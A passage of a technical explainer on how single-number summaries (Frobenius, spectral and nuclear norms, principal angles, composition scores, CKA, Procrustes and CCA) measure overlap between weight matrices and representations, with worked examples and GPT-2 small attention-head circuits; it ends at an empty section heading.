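# Single-number summaries of overlap between weight matrices and between representations

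## Weight matrices, representations and the directions they share

A neural network is a chain of numerical operations whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are large tables of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks often want to know how much two parts overlap. For example, they may ask whether a later component uses what an earlier one produced, whether two networks handle the same images or sentences in a similar way, or whether two rounds of training changed the same portion of the weights. For each question, linear algebra provides a list of numbers, often dozens or hundreds long. Published papers mostly report a single number computed from this list, but the several common ways of computing it can give conflicting results.

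### Matrices as maps and as tables

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, with the weights given by one row of the matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns the input (a, b) into (3a, 4a + 5b). This is a linear map, which means that doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. Networks alternate linear maps with simple non-linear steps, and the linear maps hold nearly all of the weights.

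Further training, such as teaching a language model to refuse harmful requests, changes the entries of its weight matrices. The weight update is the matrix after that training minus the matrix before it. The update has the same shape as the original matrix and is also a linear map, so the tools for weight matrices work on updates too.

A matrix can also be a table of measurements. To compare what networks compute, a researcher feeds in a fixed set of inputs and records how strongly each unit in a layer responds. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as the resulting table of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. Unlike a weight matrix, a representation therefore depends on which inputs the researcher picked.

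### Directions and the singular value decomposition

A list of 768 activations is an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length 1. Adding a multiple of a direction to the activations writes a signal along it, and taking the dot product with that direction reads the signal back. A subspace is the set of all arrows made by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. For example, two directions that aren't parallel produce a flat plane through the origin.

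We can see which directions matter most in the example matrix above by finding the input of length 1 that it stretches most. The squared length of the output is (3a)² + (4a + 5b)² = 25(a² + b²) + 40ab. Since a² + b² = 1 for an input of length 1, this equals 25 + 40ab. It is largest, at 45, when a and b are both 1/√2, and smallest, at 5, when b = −a. So the matrix stretches the direction (1, 1)/√2 by a factor of √45, about 6.71, and the direction (1, −1)/√2 by a factor of √5, about 2.24. These two input directions are perpendicular, and so are their outputs, (3, 9)/√2 and (3, −1)/√2, since 3 × 3 − 9 × 1 = 0.

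The whole matrix is then the sum of two very simple matrices, each of which responds to one direction and produces one direction:

| Input direction | Output direction | Strength | Rows of this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 3)/√10 | 6.71 | (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (3, −1)/√10 | 2.24 | (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |

Adding the entries in the last column gives back (3, 0) and (4, 5).

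The singular value decomposition, or SVD, does the same for a matrix of any shape. The strengths are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest. The decomposition is M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each v is an input direction, each u the matching output direction and each σ a singular value. Austin (2009), in *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*, builds the decomposition up from pictures of stretched and sheared grids, and notes that the number of non-zero singular values is the matrix's rank, the dimension of the space its outputs can fill. The map erases any input direction whose singular value is zero. Parts with small singular values can often be dropped too, because keeping only the largest few parts gives the closest possible matrix of that lower rank, as the tutorial *Six and a half intuitions for SVD* explains. Researchers therefore often use the top few directions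 to represent a whole matrix.

Suppose that further training changes the second row of the example from (4, 5) to (4.2, 5.2). The update has rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2). It has one part, with input direction (1, 1)/√2, output direction (0, 1) and strength 0.28. Its input direction is exactly the strongest input direction of the original matrix, while its output direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the strongest output direction. Because the overlap differs between the two sides, a claim that an update overlaps with the original weights has to specify whether it refers to the input or the output side.

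For a representation, the same decomposition gives the principal components, after the researcher centres the table by subtracting each column's average. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. The squared singular values, divided by the number of inputs, are the variances along those directions. Austin gives a data table of ten points in the plane with singular values of 6.04 and 0.22. The square of the first is about 750 times the square of the second, so the points lie almost on a line.

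### The residual stream and attention heads

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of activations for each token's position. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test case for this kind of research. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added.

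Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. A component reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes to the stream by adding the output of another linear map. What one component writes stays there for all later ones unless something removes it. (This picture leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, most of which the neighbouring matrices can absorb.)

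Two kinds of component share the stream. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each position separately. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. A head works in two stages:

1. Its query matrix W_Q compresses the vector at the receiving position from 768 numbers to 64, and its key matrix W_K does the same at every position that could send. The dot product of a query with a key is a score, and the head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
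2. Its value matrix W_V compresses each sending position's vector to 64 numbers. The head averages these according to the shares, and its output matrix W_O expands the average back to 768 numbers, which go into the stream at the receiving position.

Only two products of these four matrices affect what the head does. The query-key or QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, determines which positions the head takes information from. The output-value or OV matrix, W_OW_V, determines what it takes and what it writes. Both are 768 by 768, but everything passes through a 64-number bottleneck, so each has only 64 non-zero singular values, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) point out in *Talking Heads*. A head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the stream, and Elhage and colleagues observe that two heads can easily use separate subspaces and never interact.

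The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A sensible measure of overlap should therefore have the same value before and after such a rotation.

### Three questions, each with one matrix at the end

Multiplying a later component's input weights by an earlier one's output weights shows whether the later component reads what the earlier one writes. Elhage and colleagues call the product "virtual weights", because it acts like a direct connection between the two components, even if they are many layers apart. For a pair of heads, one such product is the later head's QK matrix times the earlier head's OV matrix, which has at most 64 non-zero singular values in GPT-2 small. A large singular value marks a signal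 that the earlier head writes strongly and the later one reads strongly. If the later head reads nothing from the directions that the earlier one writes to, every singular value is zero. The composition score, a common summary for pairs of heads, reduces these values to one number.

Sometimes a researcher wants to know only whether two subspaces coincide, regardless of the strengths. The researcher picks a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 for each subspace (an orthonormal basis), writes them as the columns of two matrices A and B, and computes AᵀB. For example, suppose one plane in ordinary space contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The product has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.6), so its singular values are 1 and 0.6. These are the cosines of the principal angles between the planes, which are 0 and about 53 degrees, so the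 planes share one direction and differ in the other. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, apply this to the heads of GPT-2 small, where the product is 64 by 64. A weight update often has no natural cut-off like 64, so the researcher has to decide how many of its leading directions to include in the subspace.

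To compare two representations, we start with two centred tables, X and Y, whose rows are the same inputs in the same order. The product XᵀY has a row for each unit of the first network and a column for each unit of the second, so the networks can differ in width. Each entry measures how much those two units rise and fall together. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which brought the measure CKA into wide use, compares two ways of reducing this product to a single number. One adds up the squared singular values. The other, which comes from the problem of finding the best rotation of one table onto the other (Procrustes), adds up the singular values themselves. Both also need a correction for the overall size of each table, which is calculated from the tables separately. If the researcher first rescales each table so that all its directions have equal variance,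 the singular values become canonical correlations, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, and the comparison is again between subspaces.

In all three cases the singular values carry the whole answer to "how much", because rotations cannot change them. If someone rotates the residual stream, the rotation in the earlier component's output weights cancels the one in the later component's input weights. The same cancellation happens in AᵀB. Rotating the two activation tables separately does change XᵀY, but it leaves the singular values alone. For subspaces there is a theorem to this effect. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, show that any distance between subspaces of equal dimension which ignores rotations must be a function of their principal angles. There is nothing else for it to depend on.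 (Which directions overlap is a separate matter, and the singular vectors record that.)

Ignoring rotations is harder to defend for representations than for the residual stream. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors built so that each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", where a rotated copy is not equivalent. If any invertible linear map is ignored and a layer has more units than there are inputs, all full-rank representations count as equivalent. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of which transformations to ignore should matter less for networks that solve hard tasks. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at two successive layers, and the task makes real use of every unit in the earlier layer, then that layer's units must match one to one. The condition on the units is demanding, and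 a large network with spare capacity need not meet it.

### Why researchers want one number

GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 9,504 pairs made of a head in one layer and a head in a later layer. Each pair can interact in three ways, because the earlier head's output can feed into the later head's queries, keys or values. Each interaction has its own list of up to 64 singular values, which gives 28,512 lists and up to about 1.8 million numbers. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

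The full comparison is too large to inspect by eye, and most later analyses need a single score per pair. Yamagiwa and colleagues use scores to rank the pairs, then draw the top 20 for each kind of interaction as a wiring diagram. Heat maps also need one score per pair. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses each measure to fill a grid with one cell for every pair of models or brain regions. Researchers also need a score to test whether a pair overlaps more than random matrices of the same shape would. Klabunde and colleagues even define a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two activation tables and returns one real number.

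Ye and Lim tabulate eight distances between subspaces in addition to the standard one, all computed from the same principal angles. Some use only the largest angle, while others take a sum or product over all the angles. The choice of distance can matter for practical predictions. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) studied how often a classifier confuses two classes of data when each class lies near its own subspace. The error rate depended less on the usual summary distance than on the individual angles.

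## What each summary reports for the same pair

Comparing two weight matrices, two subspaces or two representations produces a single matrix with a set of singular values. The common summaries differ in how much they emphasize large singular values relative to small ones and in what they divide the total by, and these differences can reverse a ranking.

### Three norms of one matrix

A norm gives the size of a matrix as a single number. The examples below use the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose singular values are √45 and √5.

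| Norm | Formula | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius, F(M) | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 7.07 | How long is the output for a typical input? |
| Spectral, S(M) | σ₁ | 6.71 | How long can the output get for an input of length 1? |
| Nuclear, N(M) | σ₁ + σ₂ + … | 8.94 | How well could the outputs line up with the inputs after the best rotation? |

The squared Frobenius norm is also the sum of the squared entries, 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, so computing it doesn't require the singular values. If inputs of length 1 point in random directions, the average squared length of the output is this sum divided by the number of input coordinates, which here is 50 / 2 = 25. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that this reading assumes every input direction is equally likely, which isn't true of the activations in a real network.

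The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. For a square matrix, it is also the largest diagonal sum we can get by rotating or reflecting the outputs. The diagonal sum is a simple score for how closely the outputs line up with their inputs, because each diagonal entry is how much of one input coordinate returns as the same coordinate. In the example, the sum is 3 + 5 = 8. The best rotation turns the rows into (4.47, 2.24) and (2.24, 4.47), which raises the sum to 8.94, the nuclear norm.

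Rotating the inputs or outputs leaves all three norms unchanged, and doubling the matrix doubles them. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, which is never larger than the nuclear norm, and all three are equal when only one singular value is non-zero. The gaps between them depend on how the strength is spread across directions. A matrix whose only non-zero singular value is 10 and a matrix with a hundred singular values of 1 both have a Frobenius norm of 10, but their spectral norms are 10 and 1, and their nuclear norms are 10 and 100. The Frobenius norm alone therefore doesn't show whether a matrix has one strong direction or a hundred weak ones. The spectral norm measures only the strongest direction, and the nuclear norm can be large because of thousands of directions that are each too weak to matter.

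(The notation is a trap for readers who move between papers. Double bars with a subscript star mean the nuclear norm in most work on representations, but the spectral norm in the paper on wide networks discussed next.)

### A small update to a wide matrix

The choice of norm matters a lot when one matrix has many singular values of similar size and the other has only a few large ones. This is usual early in training, because a weight matrix starts as random numbers and a training step then adds an update with few strong directions.

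Suppose a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has entries with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/64. The average square of its 4,096² entries is 1/4,096, so its squared Frobenius norm is about 4,096 and its Frobenius norm is about 64. By a result from random matrix theory, its spectral norm is approximately the standard deviation × (√rows + √columns), which is (64 + 64)/64 = 2.

Now add an update with one input direction, one output direction and a strength of 1. All three of its norms equal 1. Relative to the matrix, the update has a size of 1/64, or about 1.6%, in Frobenius norm, and 1/2, or 50%, in spectral norm. (These ratios compare the size of the update with the size of the matrix. Comparing the norm of the matrix before and after would show almost no change either way: if the update's directions are unrelated to the matrix, the spectral norm of the sum is still about 2.)

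Both percentages are right, but they describe different inputs. The random matrix turns almost any input of length 1 into an output of length about 1. For an input in a random direction, the update adds a vector of length about 1/64, so 1.6% is a fair description. For an input along the update's own input direction, the update adds a vector of length 1, about as long as the original output. Even 50% is too low for that input, because the matrix's spectral norm of 2 comes from a rare direction that it stretches twice as much as usual.

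*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) shows that training lines up the activations with the update's input direction. If the network takes one step of gradient descent on one example, the update to a layer is a column (the gradient at the layer's output, times the step size) multiplied by the row hᵀ, where h is the activations entering the layer. The update has a single part, whose input direction is h, so it acts on the example at full strength the next time the network processes it.

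With several examples per step, the update is an average of such parts. The argument then depends on two further assumptions, that the parts don't cancel and that the number of examples per step doesn't grow with the width of the network. Yang and colleagues tested how well the one-direction picture holds in small image classifiers with 300 units per hidden layer. Even with large batches, the stable rank of the update (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, a rough count of strong directions) stayed below 10, compared with a maximum possible value of 300.

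The gap between the two norms grows with the width of the network. If the random matrix has n rows and n columns, and the standard deviation of its entries is 1/√n, its spectral norm is about 2 at any width, while its Frobenius norm is about √n. The same update of strength 1 then gives the following ratios:

| Width n | Frobenius norm of the matrix | Update relative to matrix, Frobenius | Update relative to matrix, spectral |
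|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 6.3% | 50% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 65,536 | 256 | 0.4% | 50% |

A common claim about very wide networks is that their weights hardly move during training. If this were true in every sense, wide networks would keep roughly the internal features they had at random initialisation, and training would only learn how to combine them. Yang and colleagues tested the claim by training networks with three weight matrices to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 images, at widths n from 16 to 4,096. They compared two recipes for setting the initial weights and step sizes. Under the neural tangent parametrisation, an older recipe that theorists often study, the relative change in the hidden activations and the relative spectral change in the middle weight matrix both shrank as 1/√n. Under the maximal update parametrisation, which is designed to keep features changing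 at any width, both stayed roughly constant, but the relative Frobenius change in the weights still fell with width.

The weights of the networks trained by the older recipe moved less and less in both norms. The weights of the networks trained by the newer recipe did so only in Frobenius norm (or entry by entry, which gives the same ratio), and their features still changed. The spectral norm tracked the features under both recipes. The networks and the task were tiny, but the argument about norms depends on the update having few strong directions and on the activations lying along them, not on the task. If an update were spread evenly over thousands of directions, as the initial weights are, the Frobenius and spectral ratios would agree.

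This also affects training, because several methods set the size of each update as a fixed fraction of the weights' Frobenius norm. At a width of 4,096, a 10% update has a Frobenius norm of 6.4. If the update has a single direction, its spectral norm is also 6.4, more than three times that of the weights. Yang and colleagues trace the problem to earlier work, including Bernstein's own, which assumed that weights and updates spread their strength over directions in the same way.

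### Overlap between subspaces

Principal angles ignore the strengths and use only the directions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until one subspace has no directions left. As before, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB.

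The mean squared cosine of two k-dimensional subspaces is F(AᵀB)²/k. It is the average squared length that remains when a signal of length 1, in a random direction within one subspace, is projected onto the other. If both subspaces use axes from the same set of perpendicular axes, it is the fraction of axes they have in common. Yamagiwa and colleagues use the same quantity without dividing by k and call it the projection kernel.

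The mean squared cosine doesn't depend on the choice of basis, because every basis of a subspace gives the same singular values. Rotating the whole space or rescaling the weights that the subspaces came from doesn't change it either. Ignoring scale can be a drawback, since a direction that a component hardly uses counts as much as its main one.

Averaging also hides how the overlap is distributed over the angles. In pair P, two 4-dimensional subspaces have cosines (1, 0, 0, 0), so they share one direction exactly and are otherwise perpendicular. In pair Q, two other 4-dimensional subspaces have cosines (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so every direction in one lies at 60 degrees to the other.

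| Summary | Pair P | Pair Q | Which pair overlaps more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared cosine | 0.25 | 0.25 | Equal |
| Spectral norm (largest cosine) | 1 | 0.5 | P |
| Nuclear norm (sum of cosines) | 1 | 2 | Q |
| Largest angle | 90° | 60° | Q |
| Root of the summed squared angles, in radians | 2.72 | 2.09 | Q |

The last row is the standard distance between subspaces, for which a smaller value means a closer pair.

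Suppose that in each pair, an earlier component writes to one subspace and a later component reads from the other. In pair P, a signal along the shared direction arrives intact, and the later component receives nothing written along the other three. In pair Q, every signal arrives at half its amplitude. The largest cosine is the right summary of whether the components have a clean channel between them, and by that measure P is better connected. The mean squared cosine is the right summary of how much of an arbitrary signal gets through, and it is 0.25 for both pairs, though I can't think of a question about communication that this number alone would fully answer.

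The composition score takes the strengths into account. For an earlier matrix M and a later matrix L, it is F(LM) / (F(L) · F(M)). Rotating the residual stream or multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change it. If we replace each matrix by the projection onto its k-dimensional subspace, all its strengths become 1, and the mean squared cosine equals k times the squared composition score. Yamagiwa and colleagues use this relation to separate the effect of direction from that of strength.

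A high composition score usually requires a few dominant directions. Two perfectly aligned matrices score 1 if each has a single direction, but only 1/8 if each has 64 equally strong directions, because the product and both factors then each have a Frobenius norm of √64 = 8. The score also depends on how the researcher splits a computation into two matrices. Inserting an invertible map and its inverse between L and M leaves the product unchanged but generally changes the two norms in the denominator.

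### How much overlap to expect by chance

A mean squared cosine of 0.25 might be a lot or a little, depending on how much room there is. Keep one k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space fixed and pick the other at random. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Each basis direction of the random subspace is, taken alone, an arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction. Its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they have the same average, so each averages 1/d.
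2. Choose coordinates so that the first k of them span the fixed subspace. The share of the arrow's squared length that lies in that subspace then averages k × 1/d = k/d.
3. The mean squared cosine is the average of this share over the k basis directions, so it also averages k/d.

The basis directions have to be perpendicular, so they aren't independent, but that doesn't affect the average. If the subspaces have different dimensions and the researcher divides by the smaller dimension, the baseline is the larger dimension divided by d.

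For the 4-dimensional subspaces above, the chance baseline in the residual stream of GPT-2 small is 4/768, or about 0.005, so an overlap of 0.25 is about 48 times chance. In an 8-dimensional space, the baseline would be 0.5, and both pairs would overlap less than random subspaces do on average.

The subspaces of attention heads in GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions, so the baseline is 64/768, or 0.083. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive the variance for random subspaces, which here implies a standard deviation of only 0.0017. A value of 0.09 would therefore be about four standard deviations above chance. However, they advise caution about using this as a significance test. Even the type of head pairing closest to the random distribution had a noticeably different spread, and trained weights can depart from uniformly random directions for many reasons unrelated to the two heads being compared.

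Each summary needs its own baseline. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces, the entries of AᵀB have a typical size of 1/√768, so the rule for random matrices used above puts the largest singular value at roughly (8 + 8)/√768 = 0.58. Accounting for the perpendicular basis directions lowers this to about 0.55. The best-aligned pair of directions in two unrelated heads would therefore have a cosine of about 0.55, even though the heads' mean squared cosine is only 0.083. A reader who saw only the largest cosine could easily mistake such a high value for a real connection.

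### Three similarities between representations

For representations, X and Y are again the two centred tables of activations, now with n inputs. The product XᵀY is their cross-covariance, apart from a factor of n that cancels in every formula below. U and V are orthonormal bases for the spaces that the columns of X and Y span, and p is the number of columns in the narrower table. (The formula for CCA assumes that neither table has redundant columns.)

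| Summary | Formula | Unchanged by | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | F(XᵀY)² / (F(XᵀX) · F(YᵀY)) | Rotation, overall rescaling | Differences in low-variance directions |
| Procrustes similarity | N(XᵀY) / (F(X) · F(Y)) | Rotation, overall rescaling | The same, but less strongly |
| Mean squared CCA | F(UᵀV)² / p | Any invertible linear map | How much variance each direction carries |

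Linear CKA measures how closely the two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. Each network gives an n-by-n table of dot products between inputs, XXᵀ or YYᵀ. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* shows that multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing the products gives F(XᵀY)². Dividing that sum by F(XXᵀ)F(YYᵀ) gives CKA, which is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long list of numbers. "Linear" refers to the plain dot product, which other versions replace with a nonlinear measure of similarity.

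Procrustes similarity measures how closely one table fits the other after the best rotation. When both tables are scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, the squared misfit F(X − YR)² for a rotation R is 2 minus twice the sum of the diagonal entries of RᵀYᵀX. The best rotation makes that sum as large as possible, and its maximum is the nuclear norm N(XᵀY), for the reason given earlier. So the smallest squared misfit is 2 − 2N(XᵀY), and the similarity is 1 minus half of it, or N(XᵀY). *Geometric Stability* (2026) defines the measure through the misfit, which gives the same number as the formula in the table.

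Because a rotation seems to require tables of equal width, *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) projects both systems to a common number of dimensions. It treats that number as an analytical choice because the result can depend on it. The nuclear-norm formula avoids this choice, since XᵀY needn't be square. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, show that the formula gives the same result as padding the narrower table with columns of zeros, so nothing has to be discarded. They also prove that Procrustes similarity is the same as the normalised Bures similarity, which researchers compute from the two n-by-n tables without rotating anything. Papers use both names, and sometimes report the angle whose cosine is the similarity.

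Mean squared CCA (canonical correlation analysis) is also a mean squared cosine between subspaces, but these subspaces lie in the space of responses to the n inputs. Each unit's responses form a vector with n coordinates, and the vectors of a layer's units span a subspace. The measure gives the average share of a pattern in the narrower representation that a linear function of the other could reproduce, with every direction weighted equally. Other papers report the mean CCA correlation, which uses plain cosines instead of squared ones, and so the nuclear norm instead of the squared Frobenius norm.

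*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) expresses both CCA and CKA as sums over all pairs of principal components, one from each representation. The overlap for each pair is the squared cosine between the two components' patterns over the inputs. CCA adds up these overlaps with equal weight, while CKA first multiplies each one by the variances of the two components.

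### One shared direction out of eleven

Suppose that each of two representations has one direction with a variance of 100 and ten directions with a variance of 1. The high-variance direction carries the same pattern over inputs in both. The other ten directions in each are uncorrelated with everything in the other representation.

If the two representations were identical, the singular values of the cross-covariance would be 100 and ten ones. In fact the ten ones are zeros, and the three summaries charge very different amounts for the loss:

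- CKA sums the squared singular values. The total is 10,000 out of a possible 10,010, so CKA is 0.999.
- Procrustes similarity sums them without squaring. The total is 100 out of a possible 110, which gives 0.909.
- Mean squared CCA first rescales every direction to the same variance. One direction out of eleven matches, which gives 0.091.

A paper could truthfully report that these two networks are nearly identical or that they have almost nothing in common, depending on which summary it uses. The summaries can also disagree in the opposite direction, as the following cases show. In each case, every unshared direction occurs in only one of the networks.

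| Shared directions | Unshared directions | CKA | Procrustes | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of variance 100 | Ten of variance 1 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Ten of variance 1 | One of variance 100 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| One of variance 100 | 1,000 of variance 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 of variance 1 | One of variance 30 | 0.526 | 0.971 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the networks share 1,000 of their 1,001 directions. The other direction holds only 3% of the variance, but it makes up almost half of the CKA denominator because CKA squares each direction's variance. A single strong direction can therefore produce a low CKA as well as a high one.

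*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) examines the same effect by altering one principal component of a neural dataset at a time and comparing the result with the original. According to the paper, CKA is more sensitive to high-variance components because of the extra squaring.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues that it is reasonable to weight directions by variance. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, and gradient descent learns first along the high-variance directions of its input, so variance reflects something about how networks learn. A measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps would give two networks that match only in their large components the same score as two that match only in an equal number of small ones. I think this is a good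 argument against equal weights, but it isn't a reason to prefer the squared weights of CKA to the unsquared weights of Procrustes similarity. Variance is also at best a proxy for how much a network uses a direction, because a later layer can apply large weights to a low-variance direction.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) offers a different basis for choosing. It considers linear decoders, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict some target. The dot product between the two n-by-n tables, which is the numerator of CKA, has an interpretation as the average agreement between decoders fitted to the two networks. Procrustes distance doesn't equal an average of this kind, but the average difference between decoder outputs bounds it from above and below. How tight the bounds are depends on the participation ratio, a soft count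 of directions that equals the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. (In the first row of the table it is 110²/10,010, or about 1.2, although there are eleven directions.)

### When high CKA guarantees high Procrustes similarity

A CKA of exactly 1 means that the two similarity tables are proportional, and then Procrustes similarity is 1 too. What about 0.99? A CKA near enough to 1 does force the Procrustes misfit to be small, but how near it has to be depends on the number of directions. A matrix inequality due to Powers and Størmer leads to an explicit bound for the case in which both representations have the same participation ratio, PR:

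1. Scale each n-by-n similarity table so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and let D be the difference between the two. The Powers–Størmer inequality implies that 1 − Procrustes is at most N(D)/2.
2. If D has r non-zero singular values, its nuclear norm is at most √r times its Frobenius norm.
3. The squared Frobenius norm of D equals 2(1 − CKA)/PR.

Putting these together gives

1 − Procrustes ≤ √( r(1 − CKA) / (2·PR) ).

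For one shared direction and ten private ones on each side, r is 20, PR is 1.21 and 1 − CKA is 0.001. The bound is 0.091, exactly the observed shortfall from 1, so no general bound of this form can be tighter.

High CKA therefore guarantees high Procrustes similarity only if 1 − CKA is small compared with PR/r. This condition holds when the representations differ in few directions, or when many directions share the variance fairly evenly. It fails when one direction dominates and a long tail of weak ones differs. For example, if two representations share one direction of variance 1,000 and each has 1,000 private directions of variance 1, CKA is 0.999 but Procrustes similarity is only 0.5. High CKA is therefore weak evidence of high Procrustes similarity for activations with a few very strong components and a long tail of weak ones.

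Harvey and colleagues give a more general but much looser pair of bounds that needs only the ranks of the two representations. At rank 11 and a CKA of 0.999, it guarantees only that Procrustes similarity is at least 0.30. They also sampled random pairs of similarity tables, found that the two measures could differ by a factor of two or three, and concluded that researchers shouldn't expect them to behave alike in practice. Another of their results is more useful for anyone who has only CKA code. If we take the matrix square root of each similarity table before computing CKA, the result never exceeds Procrustes similarity, and the gap between them has a limit that doesn't depend on the rank. Taking the square root undoes the squaring, and in the eleven-direction example it gives 0.909, the same as Procrustes similarity.

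### Too few inputs or too few units

The k/d baseline also applies to mean squared CCA. Centring a table removes one dimension, so the columns of X and Y span subspaces of a space with n − 1 dimensions. For two unrelated representations with p units each, the expected value is p/(n − 1). With 768 units, this is 0.77 for 1,000 inputs and 0.077 for 10,000. The expected value reaches 1 at n − 1 units, so the measure can't distinguish related from unrelated representations in layers that wide.

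CKA has a chance level too. The extreme example in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) is two independent sets of Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. For these, the usual CKA formula gives about p/(n + p), which is 0.43 for p = 768 units and n = 1,000 inputs.

Whether 0.43 is too high or too low depends on what the researcher regards as a sample. If the 1,000 inputs are a sample of all possible inputs, the true value is 0 because the two networks have nothing in common, so 0.43 is too high. If the 768 units are a sample of a vast population of neurons, as in a brain recording, the true value is 1 because every input would be equally unlike every other in both full populations, so 0.43 is too low. Kang and colleagues study the second situation and find that recording too few neurons lowers both CCA and CKA. When they compared a layer of an image network with small random samples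 of the same layer, CKA should have been 1 but was far lower.

A popular correction replaces the numerator and both terms of the denominator of CKA with unbiased estimates. This removes much of the inflation from having few inputs, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally still biased. *Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no unbiased estimator exists for either CKA or Procrustes similarity. Researchers can measure the chance level by shuffling the inputs of one representation and recomputing the score. For linear CKA, if both representations have the same participation ratio, the average score over all shuffles is that ratio divided by n − 1.

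## How attention heads in GPT-2 small pass signals to one another

Many attention heads depend on what earlier heads write to the residual stream. Researchers can find these dependencies by running a model on chosen sentences and altering one head at a time, but the results hold only for those sentences. The composition score is meant to find the dependencies from the weights alone.

### The composition score and its first test

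Elhage and colleagues introduced the score, although the name came later. In its formula, F(LM) / (F(L) · F(M)), M is the OV matrix of the earlier head and L is a matrix of the later head. The choice of L depends on which input of the later head is in question:

| Type | The earlier head's output feeds into the later head's | L |
|---|---|---|
| Query composition | Queries | QK matrix, transposed |
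| Key composition | Keys | QK matrix |
| Value composition | Values | OV matrix |

The score lies between 0 and 1. Unrelated matrices score above 0, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

The composition score was tested on a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model had learned to continue repeated text using two heads in sequence. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large share of its average. A previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position just before the current one, and so marks each token with the identity of the token before it. An induction head in the second layer uses those marks in its keys. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the induction head at the second "A" attends to "B", because "B" is marked as preceded by "A", and predicts "B" as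 the next token. Key composition between the two heads should therefore be strong, and the composition score was high for such pairs.

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test on a public two-layer model with eight heads per layer. The two clearest previous-token heads should each have had a high composition score with the clearest induction head. Only one did, and many unrelated pairs had moderate scores. The score therefore only partly revealed the mechanism, even in this easy case.

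### A task with known heads

GPT-2 small is a harder test, with 144 heads in 12 layers. Its best-understood behaviour is indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which heads carry out this task and sorted them into classes. The counts below come from the slightly revised labelling that Yamagiwa and colleagues use.

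| Head class | What the heads do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Attend from a repeated word to its first occurrence | 3 |
| Previous token | Attend to the position just before | 10 |
| Induction | Attend to the token that followed the current one last time | 6 |
| S-inhibition | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name (S is for "subject") | 4 |
| Name mover | Copy the name they attend to into the prediction | 3 |
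| Backup name mover | Copy names mainly when the name movers are disabled | 8 |
| Negative name mover | Lower the prediction of the name they attend to | 2 |

In the example, a duplicate-token head at the second "John" writes a signal that the name has already occurred. The inhibition heads receive this signal through their values and write a second signal at the end of the sentence. This second signal changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

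### One part out of 64

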